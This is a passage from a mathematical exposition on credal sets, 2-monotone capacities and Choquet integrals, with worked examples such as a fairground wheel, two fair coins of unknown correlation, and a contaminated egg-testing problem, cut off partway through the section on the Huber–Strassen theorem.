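This capacity is 2-monotone, meaning that v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. The inequality holds trivially if one event contains the other. For two different single outcomes it becomes ½ + 0 ≥ 0 + 0, for a single outcome and the pair of the other two it becomes 1 + 0 ≥ 0 + ½, and for two different pairs it becomes 1 + 0 ≥ ½ + ½, which is an equality.

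### A negative mass

Möbius inversion gives each pair the mass ½ − 0 − 0 = ½. The masses of the three pairs sum to 1½, so the set of all three outcomes gets 1 − 1½ = −½. Because this mass is negative, the wheel's capacity is not a belief function. The inequality for three events also fails when the events are the three pairs, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 1½.

Three is the smallest number of outcomes for which a 2-monotone capacity can have a negative mass. Destercke and Dubois report that a capacity monotone of order k has non-negative masses on all sets of up to k outcomes, so when k = 2 any negative mass must be on a set of three or more.

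The mass −½ can't be the chance of drawing certain balls, as masses were in the urn. The formula that adds up m(A) times the minimum of f over A still holds, because it relies only on the Choquet integral being linear in the capacity. Let f pay 9 on a, 6 on b and 0 on c. The minima over the three pairs are 6, 0 and 0, and the minimum over the whole set is 0, so the formula gives ½ × 6 = 3. Integrating level by level gives the same number. Up to level 6, the payoff reaches t on a and b, which contributes 6 × ½, and from 6 to 9 it reaches t only on a, which contributes 3 × 0. The lower expectation over the core is also 3, since the worst wheel puts ½ on c, the most the rules allow, and the other ½ on b. For any payoff on this wheel, h(f) is the average of the two lowest amounts.

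Negative masses break the link between masses and the core. In the urn, every way of dividing the mass 2/3 between black and yellow gave a distribution in the core. Chateauneuf and Jaffray (2008), in *Some Characterizations of Lower Probabilities and Other Monotone Capacities*, study this kind of link for general capacities. They prove that every distribution in the core has a certain property, and that the property guarantees membership only if the capacity is monotone of every order. On the wheel, if we give a the masses of both pairs that contain it, and give b both the mass of {b, c} and the −½, we get the distribution (1, 0, 0), which breaks the fair's rules because a has probability greater than one half.

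### Why sorting finds the worst case

For the wheel, the Choquet integral and the lower expectation over the core agree. On a finite set of outcomes, they agree for every payoff exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone. The proof also shows how to find the worst distribution.

List the outcomes from the highest payoff to the lowest as x₁, …, xₙ, and let Sᵢ be the set of the first i of them, with S₀ empty. The Choquet integral multiplies each v(Sᵢ) by the drop in payoff from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, adds up the products and then adds the lowest payoff. If we collect the terms that contain f(xᵢ), its coefficient is

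q(xᵢ) = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

These numbers are non-negative because v never falls when an event grows, and they add up to v(X) = 1. So q is a probability distribution, and the Choquet integral is the ordinary expected value q(f). For the payoff (9, 6, 0) on the wheel, q is (0, ½, ½).

Lloyd Shapley used these distributions in game theory in *Cores of Convex Games* (1971), where v(A) is the amount that a coalition A can earn. Players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the coalition's earnings. Game theorists call the resulting list of payments a marginal vector.

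The Choquet integral q(f) never exceeds the lower expectation of f over the core, whether or not v is 2-monotone. Any P in the core gives each Sᵢ at least v(Sᵢ), and expanding P(f) over these sets multiplies each P(Sᵢ) by a non-negative drop in payoff, so P(f) ≥ q(f). *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states this bound for lower probabilities, with equality under 2-monotonicity, and uses Choquet integrals to define a distance between capacities.

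Now suppose that v is 2-monotone. We need to show that q lies in the core, that is, q(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A. Add the members of A one at a time in payoff order. When we add xᵢ, let B be the set of members already added. The events B∪{xᵢ} and Sᵢ₋₁ have union Sᵢ and intersection B, so 2-monotonicity gives

v(Sᵢ) + v(B) ≥ v(B∪{xᵢ}) + v(Sᵢ₋₁).

Rearranging gives q(xᵢ) ≥ v(B∪{xᵢ}) − v(B), the amount by which xᵢ raises the value of B. Summing over the members of A gives q(A) ≥ v(A). So q is in the core and attains the lower bound q(f).

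For the other direction, suppose the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation for every payoff. Take any events A and B, and let f be the sum of their indicators, which pays 2 on A∩B, 1 on the rest of A∪B and 0 elsewhere. Its Choquet integral is v(A∪B) + v(A∩B), which by assumption is also its lower expectation. The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, which here are v(A) and v(B). Hence v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B), which is the 2-monotone inequality.

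Without the inequality, the sorting method can produce a distribution outside the core. The slack capacity from the definitions gives 0.9 to "sun or cloud" and to "sun or rain" but 0 to sun. If sun pays most and rain least, sorting gives 0 to sun, 0.9 to cloud and 0.1 to rain. That distribution gives "sun or rain" 0.1, but the core requires at least 0.9. A bet of 1 on sun has a Choquet integral of 0, although its expected value is at least 0.8 under every distribution in the core.

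The equality for 2-monotone capacities extends to infinite sets of outcomes. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016) state it in *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability* for bounded payoffs that meet a continuity condition. The minimum then runs over finitely additive probabilities, a larger class than the countably additive ones of standard probability theory.

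### What the sort saves

The sorting method uses n − 1 values of v, since v(X) is always 1, while the general linear program has about 2ⁿ constraints, one for each event. With twenty outcomes, the method uses 19 values and the linear program has 1,048,574 constraints.

Sorting helps most when v has a formula. Destercke and Dubois give one for credal sets defined by a lower and an upper bound on each outcome's probability. For these sets, v(A) is the larger of the sum of the lower bounds inside A and 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds outside A. On the wheel the lower bounds are 0 and the upper bounds are ½, so a pair gets the larger of 0 and 1 − ½, which is ½. But with such bounds the linear program needs only two constraints per outcome, so sorting saves much less here.

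The distribution q depends on the payoff only through the order of the outcomes, so payoffs that rank the outcomes in the same way share a worst-case distribution. If the payoff gives each outcome a different value, q is the only minimiser, so it is a corner of the core. Destercke and Dubois report that every corner arises from some order. There are n! orders, so a core on twenty outcomes can have up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ corners. Sorting the outcomes by payoff finds a minimising corner without listing the others.

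The wheel has six payoff orders but only three corners, because swapping the two lowest-paying outcomes leaves q unchanged. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which the payoffs that make a given corner the worst case form a cone, and all payoffs with the same order lie in one of these cones. Each of the wheel's three cones contains the payoffs of two orders.

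### Payoffs that cannot hedge each other

Two payoffs are comonotone if they never rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders. On the wheel, the payoffs (9, 6, 0) and (4, 1, 1) are comonotone. They are worth 3 and 1, and the sum of the payoffs, (13, 7, 1), is worth 4, the average of 7 and 1. The payoffs (9, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 9) are not comonotone, since they rank a and c in opposite orders. Each is worth 3, but their sum, (9, 12, 9), is worth 9. Holding both hedges against a bad wheel, which adds 3 to the value.

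Every Choquet integral is additive on comonotone payoffs. If f and g are comonotone, one order of the outcomes sorts f, g and f + g, so all three have the same q, and q(f + g) = q(f) + q(g). David Schmeidler proved the converse in *Integral Representation without Additivity* (1986). If a functional h is monotone, gives the constant payoff 1 the value 1 and is additive on comonotone payoffs, then h is the Choquet integral of the capacity v(A) = h(indicator of A).

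The proof is short for a crisp infradistribution h. Any non-negative payoff f is a sum of slices, each a positive multiple of the indicator of some Sᵢ. The slices are comonotone because the sets Sᵢ are nested. If h is additive over comonotone payoffs, h(f) is the sum of h's values on the slices. By the scaling rule, each value is the slice's height times v(Sᵢ), so the sum is the Choquet integral of f. Adding a constant, as before, extends the result to payoffs with negative values.

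So a crisp infradistribution is a Choquet integral exactly when it is additive on comonotone payoffs. Its capacity is then 2-monotone, by the argument with two indicators. Two closed convex sets with the same lower expectations are equal, so the credal set is the core of this capacity. For a single credal set, this settles when the capacity's values on events are enough to compute h(f).

A condition on arbitrary pairs of payoffs does the same job. Write f∨g for the payoff that takes the larger of f and g in each outcome, and f∧g for the one that takes the smaller. The condition is

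h(f∨g) + h(f∧g) ≥ h(f) + h(g).

When f and g are indicators, this is the 2-monotone inequality. If h is the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity, the condition follows by applying that inequality to the events "f ≥ t" and "g ≥ t" for each t and integrating over t, because their union is the event "f∨g ≥ t" and their intersection is the event "f∧g ≥ t".

Conversely, suppose that a crisp h satisfies the condition, and take g to be a constant c. Then f∧c is the part of f below level c, and f∨c is c plus the part above it. Subtracting c from both sides of the condition shows that the values of h on the two parts add up to at least h(f). Concavity and scaling already make h(f) at least this sum, so the two are equal. Cutting f at each of its levels then shows that h(f) is the Choquet integral of f.

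De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, extend the equivalence to exact functionals, which are lower expectations multiplied by a non-negative constant, and allow infinitely many outcomes. They prove that an exact functional is 2-monotone if and only if it is comonotone additive, and if and only if it is a Choquet integral.

### An extreme point that is not sharp

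The mixtures of sharp infradistributions are exactly the belief functions. The wheel's h has a negative mass, so it is not a belief function and therefore not such a mixture. It is also not a mixture of any crisp infradistributions other than h itself.

To see this, suppose that h = p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₂ with p strictly between 0 and 1, and let C₁ and C₂ be the credal sets of h₁ and h₂. Since the two minimisations are independent, h is the lower expectation over all distributions pP₁ + (1 − p)P₂ with P₁ in C₁ and P₂ in C₂. This set of distributions is the Minkowski sum of pC₁ and (1 − p)C₂, and it must equal the wheel's triangle, which we call T.

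Each corner of T splits in only one way into a point of C₁ and a point of C₂. For each side of T, some payoff is lowest on T along exactly that side. Its minimisers in C₁ and C₂, weighted by p and 1 − p, add up to the side, so in each set they form a segment parallel to it or a single point. C₁ is therefore a triangle with sides parallel to those of T, so it is a copy of T scaled by some factor s₁, possibly 0. Likewise, C₂ is a copy scaled by a factor s₂. Side lengths add with the same weights, so p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂ = 1.

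Let x, y and z be the smallest probabilities of a, b and c in a copy of T with factor s. At each corner of the copy, one outcome has its smallest probability and the other two are s/2 above theirs. The probabilities add up to 1, so x + y + z + s = 1. Hence s is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if x, y and z are all 0, in which case the copy is T itself. Since the weighted average of s₁ and s₂ is 1, both factors are 1, and C₁ and C₂ are both T.

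An extreme point of a convex collection is a member that is not a mixture of two others. Kosoy and Appel proved that every sharp infradistribution is an extreme point of the crisp ones. They thought there were almost certainly others but gave no example. The wheel is an example. It is not sharp, because its credal set is not the set of all distributions on some set of outcomes.

The walking-tour guide's forecasts contain another extreme point, the minimum of f(sun) and ⅓f(cloud) + ⅔f(rain), which has weight 0.3 in their h. Its credal set is the segment from certain sun to the lottery between cloud and rain. A segment splits only into parallel segments, and no longer segment in that direction fits inside the large triangle, so the minimum is extreme. Unlike the wheel's h, it is not a Choquet integral.

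Suppose again that h = p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₂, where h is now a Choquet integral. Each component's value for a sum of two payoffs is at least the sum of its values for the two payoffs. When the payoffs are comonotone, equality holds for h, so it must hold for both components. This makes both components comonotone additive, and hence Choquet integrals. Therefore a 2-monotone capacity that is extreme among 2-monotone capacities is also extreme among all crisp infradistributions.

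Cuzzolin proves that the 2-monotone capacities on a finite set form a convex set. With three outcomes, we can find its extreme points by hand. The masses on single outcomes are non-negative, so we can split them off as certainties of a, b or c. After rescaling, what is left gives single outcomes 0 and the three pairs some values x, y and z. For 2-monotonicity, no two of these may add up to more than 1. The region of allowed values has five corners:

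- (0, 0, 0), the sharp infradistribution on all three outcomes;
- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sharp ones on the three pairs;
- (½, ½, ½), the wheel.

So every 2-monotone capacity on three outcomes is a mixture of the seven sharp infradistributions and the wheel. Unlike the masses of a belief function, the weights are not always unique. For instance, two thirds of the wheel and one third of total ignorance give the same h as an equal mixture of the sharp infradistributions on the three pairs.

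With more outcomes, the extreme points get harder to list. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) notes that Shapley listed all of them for four outcomes, and it gives a test for extremality that uses the core. Supermodular functions are those that satisfy the 2-monotone inequality. *Basic facts concerning supermodular functions* (2016) adds that each extreme function, once put in a standard form, can be multiplied by a positive integer to make all its values integers. For example, doubling the wheel's values gives 0, 1 and 2.

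*Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (Quaeghebeur 2012) also gives a method for credal sets in general. It fixes a finite list of payoffs, reduces Walley's coherence conditions on their prices to finitely many inequalities, and uses standard software to compute the corners. The corners depend on the list. For three outcomes and the payoffs (1, ½, 0) and (0, ⅔, 1), they are the three certainties and total ignorance. Adding bets on the single outcomes to the list produces four more. Quaeghebeur also proves that if a bet on an outcome is on the list, certainty of that outcome is the only corner that gives the bet a positive price. The wheel is consistent with this, since its price for a bet on any one sector is 0.

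### The most uncertain distribution in the set

Machine-learning systems that predict with credal sets often need one number for how uncertain a prediction is. A common choice is the upper entropy, which is the largest entropy of any distribution in the credal set. The entropy of a distribution p is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kosoy and Appel's entropy for infradistributions equals the upper entropy when the infradistribution is crisp. They interpret it as the expected message length that the best code can guarantee when an adversary picks the distribution.

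The wheel, the urn and the core of the guide's capacity all contain the uniform distribution, so all three have an upper entropy of log 3, as do a fair three-way draw and total ignorance about three outcomes. Upper entropy measures total uncertainty and cannot separate chance from ignorance. Chau and colleagues propose a measure of ignorance alone, the largest gap any payoff can have between its Choquet integrals under the upper and the lower probability. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap is 2/3 for the urn, ½ for the wheel, 0.3 for the guide's capacity and 0 for the fair draw.

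Suppose an inspector finds that sector a covers at most a fifth of the wheel. The lower probability of "b or c" rises to 0.8, those of b and c rise to 0.3 each, and the other values stay the same. The uniform distribution is now outside the set. Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral published a method for this problem in 2006. It finds the event with the highest lower probability per outcome, which here is "b or c" with 0.8/2 = 0.4, and gives each of its outcomes that amount. It then removes the event, reduces the remaining values of v accordingly and repeats. Sector a gets the remaining 0.2, so the most uncertain distribution is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

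*Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) shows that the best event can be found in polynomial time, without checking all 2ⁿ events. Abellán and Moral had called this problem difficult. For a fixed number λ, the function v(A) − λ|A| still satisfies the 2-monotone inequality, so it can be maximised in polynomial time. Repeating this for at most n values of λ finds the best event. A different algorithm, which splits the set of outcomes recursively, needs only about n maximisations for the whole problem.

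| Information that defines the credal set | Earlier cost | Cost for Vu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| any 2-monotone capacity | no polynomial bound | about n maximisations |
| masses of a belief function | said to be exponential | about n maximum-flow computations |
| a degree of possibility for each outcome | n² | n |
| lower and upper bounds for each outcome | n² | n log(n/ε), for an error of ε |

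In the row on possibility, the upper probability of an event is the highest degree of any outcome in it. For lower and upper bounds, the solution gives each outcome a common level x if its bounds allow it and the bound nearest x otherwise. A one-dimensional search finds x. On the inspected wheel, x is 0.4, and sector a gets its upper bound of 0.2.

In the general case, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. One well-known maximisation algorithm needs on the order of n⁵ evaluations of v, which for twenty outcomes is 3.2 million, about three times the number of events. Vu and colleagues therefore recommend an approximate method, Frank–Wolfe, for large problems. It starts from some distribution in the credal set and replaces the entropy with its tangent there, a linear function that acts as a payoff. Sorting finds the corner of the credal set that maximises this payoff. The method then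 moves to the point of highest entropy on the line segment between the current distribution and that corner, and repeats. Each round also gives an upper limit on how much more entropy can be gained, so the user knows when to stop.

The paper tests this on a laptop with capacities of the form v(A) = g(P(A)), where P is a random distribution and g is a convex function such as the square. Each run stopped once the relative error was below 0.1%. With 20,000 outcomes, the iterations took about 0.14 to 0.21 seconds, but finding a starting distribution with no zeros took 4 to 6 seconds, because this step averages one corner per outcome. Replacing log p by log(p + ε) makes any single corner a valid start. With this change, problems with 500,000 outcomes took roughly 4 to 6 seconds to solve.

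The sorting method suits these capacities unusually well, because one running total of P along the sorted list gives every value of v that it needs. It would take longer for a capacity that is slow to evaluate. The authors report no running times for their exact algorithm on general capacities, so its practical speed is still unknown.

They compared their search with Abellán and Moral's earlier algorithm for lower and upper bounds. With ten million outcomes, the new method took about 0.3 seconds and the old one 13 to 25 seconds, depending on how loose the bounds were. With a hundred million, the times were about 3 seconds and 16 to 27 seconds. The new method was thus at least 40 times faster on the smaller problem and 5 to 10 times faster on the larger one. The old algorithm's time grew by less than a quarter between the two sizes, so its quadratic worst case did not appear in these tests.

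## Two fair coins with unknown correlation: credal sets that Choquet integrals misjudge

A gambler knows that each of two coins is fair but knows nothing about how the tosses depend on each other. Someone may have soldered the coins together so that they always match, or so that they always differ, and the gambler can't rule out anything in between. Call the probability of two heads a. Since the first coin is fair, heads followed by tails has probability ½ − a. Since the second coin is fair, so does tails followed by heads. That leaves a for two tails:

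p(HH, HT, TH, TT) = (a, ½ − a, ½ − a, a), with a between 0 and ½.

The credal set is a line segment from "always differ" (a = 0) to "always match" (a = ½), and independent coins are the point a = ¼.

Statisticians call the set of all joint distributions with given marginals a Fréchet class. Insurers study such sets because the joint distribution of a portfolio determines its premiums, reinsurance prices and solvency capital, but they rarely know the dependence precisely (*Joint Exclusivity*, 2026). Fréchet's theorem of 1951, the starting point of *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026), says that if two events have probabilities u and v, the probability that both happen is at least the larger of 0 and u + v − 1, and at most the smaller of u and v. For two fair coins, the probability that both land heads is therefore between 0 and ½.

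The expected value of a payoff f changes linearly with a, so the worst case is at one end of the segment:

h(f) = ½ · min(f(HH) + f(TT), f(HT) + f(TH)).

### Where the sorting method goes wrong

Let f be the number of heads. Its expected value is 2a + (½ − a) + (½ − a) = 1 whatever a is, so h(f) = 1. To compute the Choquet integral, we need the lower probabilities.

| Event | Lower probability |
|---|---|
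| any single outcome | 0 |
| a given coin shows a given face (four events) | ½ |
| the coins match | 0 |
| the coins differ | 0 |
| any three outcomes | ½ |

The lower probability of at least one head is ½ and that of two heads is 0, so the Choquet integral of the number of heads is ½ + 0 = ½, when the correct value is 1. The ½ requires coins that always match and the 0 requires coins that always differ, so no single value of a gives both. With the outcomes ordered HH, HT, TH, TT, the sorting method gives the distribution (0, ½, 0, ½), in which the second coin always lands tails even though it should be fair.

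The capacity is not 2-monotone. "First coin heads" and "second coin heads" each have lower probability ½, their union has ½ and their intersection has 0, so 2-monotonicity would require ½ + 0 ≥ ½ + ½, which is false.

Still, the values of v determine this credal set exactly. "First coin heads" and "first coin tails" both have probability at least ½, so both have exactly ½, and the same goes for the second coin. The core of v is therefore the segment itself, even though the Choquet integral for v does not always give the minimum expectation over it.

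Let f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ f₃ ≥ f₄ be the four payoffs. For this set, the Choquet integral is ½(f₂ + f₄) if the two best outcomes have a face in common, such as HH and HT, and ½(f₃ + f₄) otherwise. The integral equals h unless the best and worst outcomes differ in both coins, in which case it is too low by half the smaller of f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄. This is the case for eight of the 24 possible orders. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the error is at most ¼, which is reached when the payoff is half the number of heads.

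The error gets worse with more coins. With ten fair coins and unknown dependence, the expected number of heads is 5. For k up to 5, the probability of at least k heads is lowest when either all ten coins show heads or exactly k − 1 of them do, which gives a lower probability of (6 − k)/(11 − k). For larger k, the lower probability is 0. The Choquet integral is the sum of these ten lower probabilities, about 1.77, which is almost two thirds below the true value of 5.

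Risk analysts can make this error without mentioning capacities. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) divides the range of each uncertain input into slices with known probabilities. It leaves the probabilities of the combinations unknown, except that they must add up to the right total for each slice. For each threshold, it then finds the smallest and largest probability that the model's output stays within it. These bounds are correct, but bounds on the mean calculated from them alone would be Choquet integrals, and could be too wide because different dependences are worst at different thresholds. For the number of heads in two tosses, the threshold bounds allow any mean from ½ to 1½.

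### The free product

The fairness of the first coin alone is a belief function. It has mass ½ on {HH, HT} and ½ on {TH, TT}, and its lower expectation is

h₁(f) = ½ · min(f(HH), f(HT)) + ½ · min(f(TH), f(TT)).

The second coin's fairness similarly gives a belief function h₂, with masses on {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. The two-coin set is the intersection of the two cores. So sorting may work for each of two hypotheses but not for the claim that both are true.

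In infra-Bayesian theory, the pullback of an infradistribution along a map is the least informative infradistribution on the inputs that gives the original one on the outputs. Here h₁ is the pullback of a fair coin along the map that keeps the first toss and drops the second. The supremum of two infradistributions is the intersection of their sets. The free product of two infradistributions is the supremum of their pullbacks to the space of pairs. The free product of two ordinary probability distributions is their Fréchet class.

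Not every supremum exists. For example, "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" have no supremum because they have no distribution in common. However, the free product of two credal sets always exists, because it contains the independent combination of any distribution from one with any distribution from the other.

The supremum also has a formula in terms of payoffs. For credal sets it reduces to

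h(f) = the maximum of h₁(g₁) + h₂(g₂) over all payoffs g₁ and g₂ with g₁ + g₂ ≤ f.

The number of heads is g₁ + g₂, where g₁ equals 1 if the first coin shows heads and 0 otherwise, and g₂ does the same for the second coin. Each has value ½, so the total is 1, which is correct. We can value each part by sorting outcomes, but finding the best split is an optimisation problem.

Dempster's rule combines the same two belief functions differently. It intersects {HH, HT} with {HH, TH}, each of mass ½, and gives {HH} mass ½ × ½ = ¼. The other three outcomes also get ¼ each, so the combined belief function makes the coins independent. The rule treats the two belief functions as independent evidence, just as it assumed that the two witnesses to the burglary made unrelated errors, and this assumption removes all doubt about the correlation.

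### Two evenly matched players

The two linear equations p(HH) + p(HT) = ½ and p(HH) + p(TH) = ½ also define the two-coin set. The set of all distributions that satisfy some given linear equations is an affine credal set, and fixing the probabilities of a few events always gives one. *Stuart Armstrong's Shortform* calls such an assignment a partial probability distribution, and a reply to the post points out that each one has its own crisp infradistribution. Armstrong notes that the probabilities of A, B and their union imply the probability of their intersection. If the gambler learned the probability of at least one head, they would therefore know a.

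An equation can also relate two probabilities without fixing either. Suppose two chess players are equally strong, and nobody knows how often they draw. Outcome 1 is a win for the first player, outcome 2 a win for the second, and outcome 3 a draw. The credal set contains every distribution with p₁ = p₂. In the triangle of all distributions, it is the line segment from a guaranteed draw, (0, 0, 1), to a fair contest without draws, (½, ½, 0). *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a study of learning with such hypotheses, has an example in which every credal set is a line segment through the centre of the triangle, including this one.

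The events "1 or draw" and "2 or draw" each have lower probability ½, and every other event except the whole set has lower probability 0. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) notes that every credal set's lower probability on three outcomes is 2-monotone, so this one is too. It is also a belief function, with mass ½ on "1 or draw" and ½ on "2 or draw". The Choquet integral therefore equals the lower expectation over the core.

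The core is too big. It contains every distribution with p₁ ≤ ½ and p₂ ≤ ½, including (0, ½, ½), in which the first player never wins. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the first player wins, loses 1 if the second wins, and pays nothing for a draw. Its expected value is exactly 0 when the players are equally strong, but its lower expectation over the core is −½. The event numbers don't encode that the players are equally strong, so no formula based only on them can recover it. The guide's two forecasts had the same problem.

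Any credal set with the chess players' event numbers must contain (½, ½, 0), the only point of the core where a draw has probability 0, and (0, 0, 1), the only point where a draw is certain. So the line p₁ = p₂ is the smallest such set and the core is the largest, and the bet can be worth anything from −½ to 0, depending on the set. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) proves, for lower probabilities in general, that the largest disagreement between two credal sets with the same event numbers always occurs when one of them is the core, and it gives an algorithm for calculating that disagreement.

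### A safe bound

For any credal set with lower probability v and any payoff f,

Choquet integral of f ≤ lowest expected value over the core of v ≤ h(f).

The first inequality follows from the proof of the sorting method, and the second holds because the credal set lies inside the core. The loss comes from the first inequality for the two coins and from the second for the chess players.

The Choquet integral therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the expected payoff. If a contract costs 0.4 and its Choquet integral is 0.5, its expected payoff exceeds its price under every distribution in the set. If the Choquet integral of f − g is positive, f has a higher expected payoff than g under every distribution in the set. Failing either test proves nothing, however. Someone who ranked options by their Choquet integrals would choose a certain 0.6 over a payoff equal to the number of heads, even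 though the expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set.

The bound also does not always save computation. Finding h(f) for an affine set takes one linear program, while the Choquet integral takes a linear program of the same size for each value of v it needs, unless v has a formula.

The Choquet integral of the two-coin capacity isn't an infradistribution because it isn't concave. It assigns ½ to a bet on either coin and also ½ to the two bets together, so an agent that used it would see no benefit in adding the second bet to the first.

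### Outer approximations and their loss

One remedy is to replace v by an outer approximation, a 2-monotone capacity Q with Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every event A. The core of Q contains the original credal set, so Q adds no information. Q is undominated if no other 2-monotone capacity has a core that contains the credal set and is a proper subset of Q's core.

Montes, Miranda and Vicig (2018), in *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities*, measure the loss by summing v(A) − Q(A) over all events, a distance Pietro Baroni and Vicig proposed earlier. Their first example is the two-coin set with different labels. By 2-monotonicity, the values that Q gives to "first coin heads" and "second coin heads" add up to at most Q({HH, HT, TH}) + Q({HH}), which is at most ½. The same bound holds for the two events with tails. The values of these four events add up to 2 under v and at most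 1 under Q, so the loss is at least 1.

They give two capacities that reach this minimum. The first gives all four single-coin events the value 0.25, and the second gives 0.3 to those of one coin and 0.2 to those of the other. Both are mixtures of h₁ and h₂, the first with weights ½ and ½ and the second with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Every mixture of h₁ and h₂ has a loss of exactly 1, including h₁ alone, which drops the constraint that the second coin is fair. The mixtures differ only in how much of the information about each coin they discard.

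| Description used | Total loss | Value of 1 on "first coin heads" | Value of the number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact set | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| first coin fair, second unknown (h₁) | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| even mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| each outcome has probability at most ½ | 2 | 0 | ½ |
| total ignorance | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row uses only bounds on single outcomes, which Destercke and Dubois recommend as an easy approximation. Montes and co-authors prove that the best such approximation is unique. Finding the best 2-monotone approximation requires solving a linear program whose unknowns are the masses of Q. The program has 44 constraints for four outcomes and about 51 million for twenty.

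The best 2-monotone approximation need not be unique, so users need a way to choose. Minimising the sum of squared losses always gives a single answer, which for the coins is the even mixture. Montes and colleagues nevertheless prefer the unsquared sum, because it measures the added imprecision on the same scale as the imprecision already there. They reject some other distances, including the largest total variation distance (the biggest difference in the probability of any event) between a member of one credal set and a member of the other. For the coins, this distance equals 1 for every outer approximation, so it can't distinguish a good one from total ignorance. Bronevich and Augustin (2009), in *Approximation of Coherent Lower Probabilities by 2-Monotone Measures*, had already characterised the undominated approximations and given iterative algorithms for them. Miranda, Montes and Vicig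 (2021), in *On the selection of an optimal outer approximation*, return to the problem of choosing one.

For a single payoff, there is no reason to approximate v by Q. Q is never above v, so its Choquet integral is never above that of v, and v gives a bound at least as good. Q is useful when the result has to go into another calculation, because its Choquet integral is a concave lower expectation with a credal set whose corners can be found by sorting.

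Summing the losses over events also fails to detect the chess players' problem. Their lower probability is already 2-monotone, so its best approximation is itself, with a loss of 0, but the value of the bet between the players still falls from 0 to −½.

### Where affine sets and cores overlap

Some affine credal sets pass the test. In Ellsberg's urn the equations are p(red) = ⅓ and p(black) + p(yellow) = ⅔, and the set is the core of a belief function. This holds whenever the equations give the probability of each cell of a partition, a division of the outcomes into non-overlapping groups. As in the urn, the worst case puts each cell's probability on the outcome in that cell with the lowest payoff, so the belief function's masses are the cells' probabilities.

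No other affine sets are cores of 2-monotone capacities. For a 2-monotone capacity, each order of the outcomes gives a corner of the core. Swapping two neighbours in the order can only move probability between those two outcomes, and repeated swaps lead from any order to any other. We link two outcomes if some swap moves probability between them, and call a group of outcomes connected by links a cell. The total probability of each cell is then the same at every corner, and therefore throughout the core.

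Any linear equation that holds throughout the core still holds after probability moves between linked outcomes, and hence between any two outcomes in the same cell. So if the core is affine, it contains every distribution with the right cell totals and is therefore the set for that partition. The set for the two coins does not have this form, because moving within it changes all four probabilities at once. The line p₁ = p₂ does not either, because the probabilities of the two wins have to rise and fall together.

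Conversely, most cores are not affine. Up to scaling, the three corners of the fairground wheel's core satisfy only one common linear equation, which says that probabilities add up to 1. An affine set that contains them must therefore contain every distribution on the three sectors, including the one where the wheel always stops at a.

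## Testing between two contaminated distributions: the Huber–Strassen theorem

A grocer has an unlabelled crate of eggs from one of two farms. An egg is small, medium or large with probabilities P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at Hill Farm and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) at Lake Farm. To judge which farm the crate came from, the grocer can draw eggs at random and multiply their likelihood ratios, where an egg's ratio is the probability of its size under P₁ divided by that under P₀. The ratio is 1/6 for a small egg, 1 for a medium one and 6 for a large one, so two large eggs favour Lake Farm by 36 to 1.

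But suppose up to 10% of either farm's eggs come from an outside supplier the grocer knows nothing about. If Hill Farm's supplier sends only large eggs, 19% of Hill Farm's eggs are large instead of 10%, and a ratio of 6 overstates the evidence. Each farm now corresponds to a credal set, and the grocer has to test one set against the other.

### Contamination as a belief function

Hill Farm's credal set contains every distribution 0.9P₀ + 0.1H, where H is any distribution on the three sizes. Statisticians call this a contamination set. If an event A leaves out at least one size, the supplier may send no eggs of the sizes in A, so the lower probability of A is 0.9P₀(A). The lower probability of the set of all three sizes is 1. Möbius inversion gives masses of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 on small, medium and large, 0 on each pair, and 0.1 on the set of all three sizes. No mass is negative, so the lower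 probability is a belief function, as in Ellsberg's urn.

The contamination set is also the whole core. Any distribution in the core gives each size at least 0.9 times its probability under P₀. What is left over adds up to 0.1, and this remainder is 0.1H for some H. The lower expectation is

h₀(f) = 0.9P₀(f) + 0.1·min f,

so as an infradistribution the contamination set is a mixture of an ordinary distribution and total ignorance, with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

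### The two farms at their most alike

Suppose the grocer must decide after one egg and blames Lake Farm if the egg's size is in some set A. Let V₀ and V₁ be the upper probabilities under the two credal sets, so that V₀(A) = 0.9P₀(A) + 0.1 for any non-empty A. The highest chance of wrongly blaming Lake Farm is V₀(A), and the highest chance of failing to blame it when it is responsible is V₁(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ contains the sizes outside A.

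| Sizes for which the grocer blames Lake Farm | V₀(A) | V₁(Aᶜ) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| large | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| medium or large | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| all | 1 | 0 |

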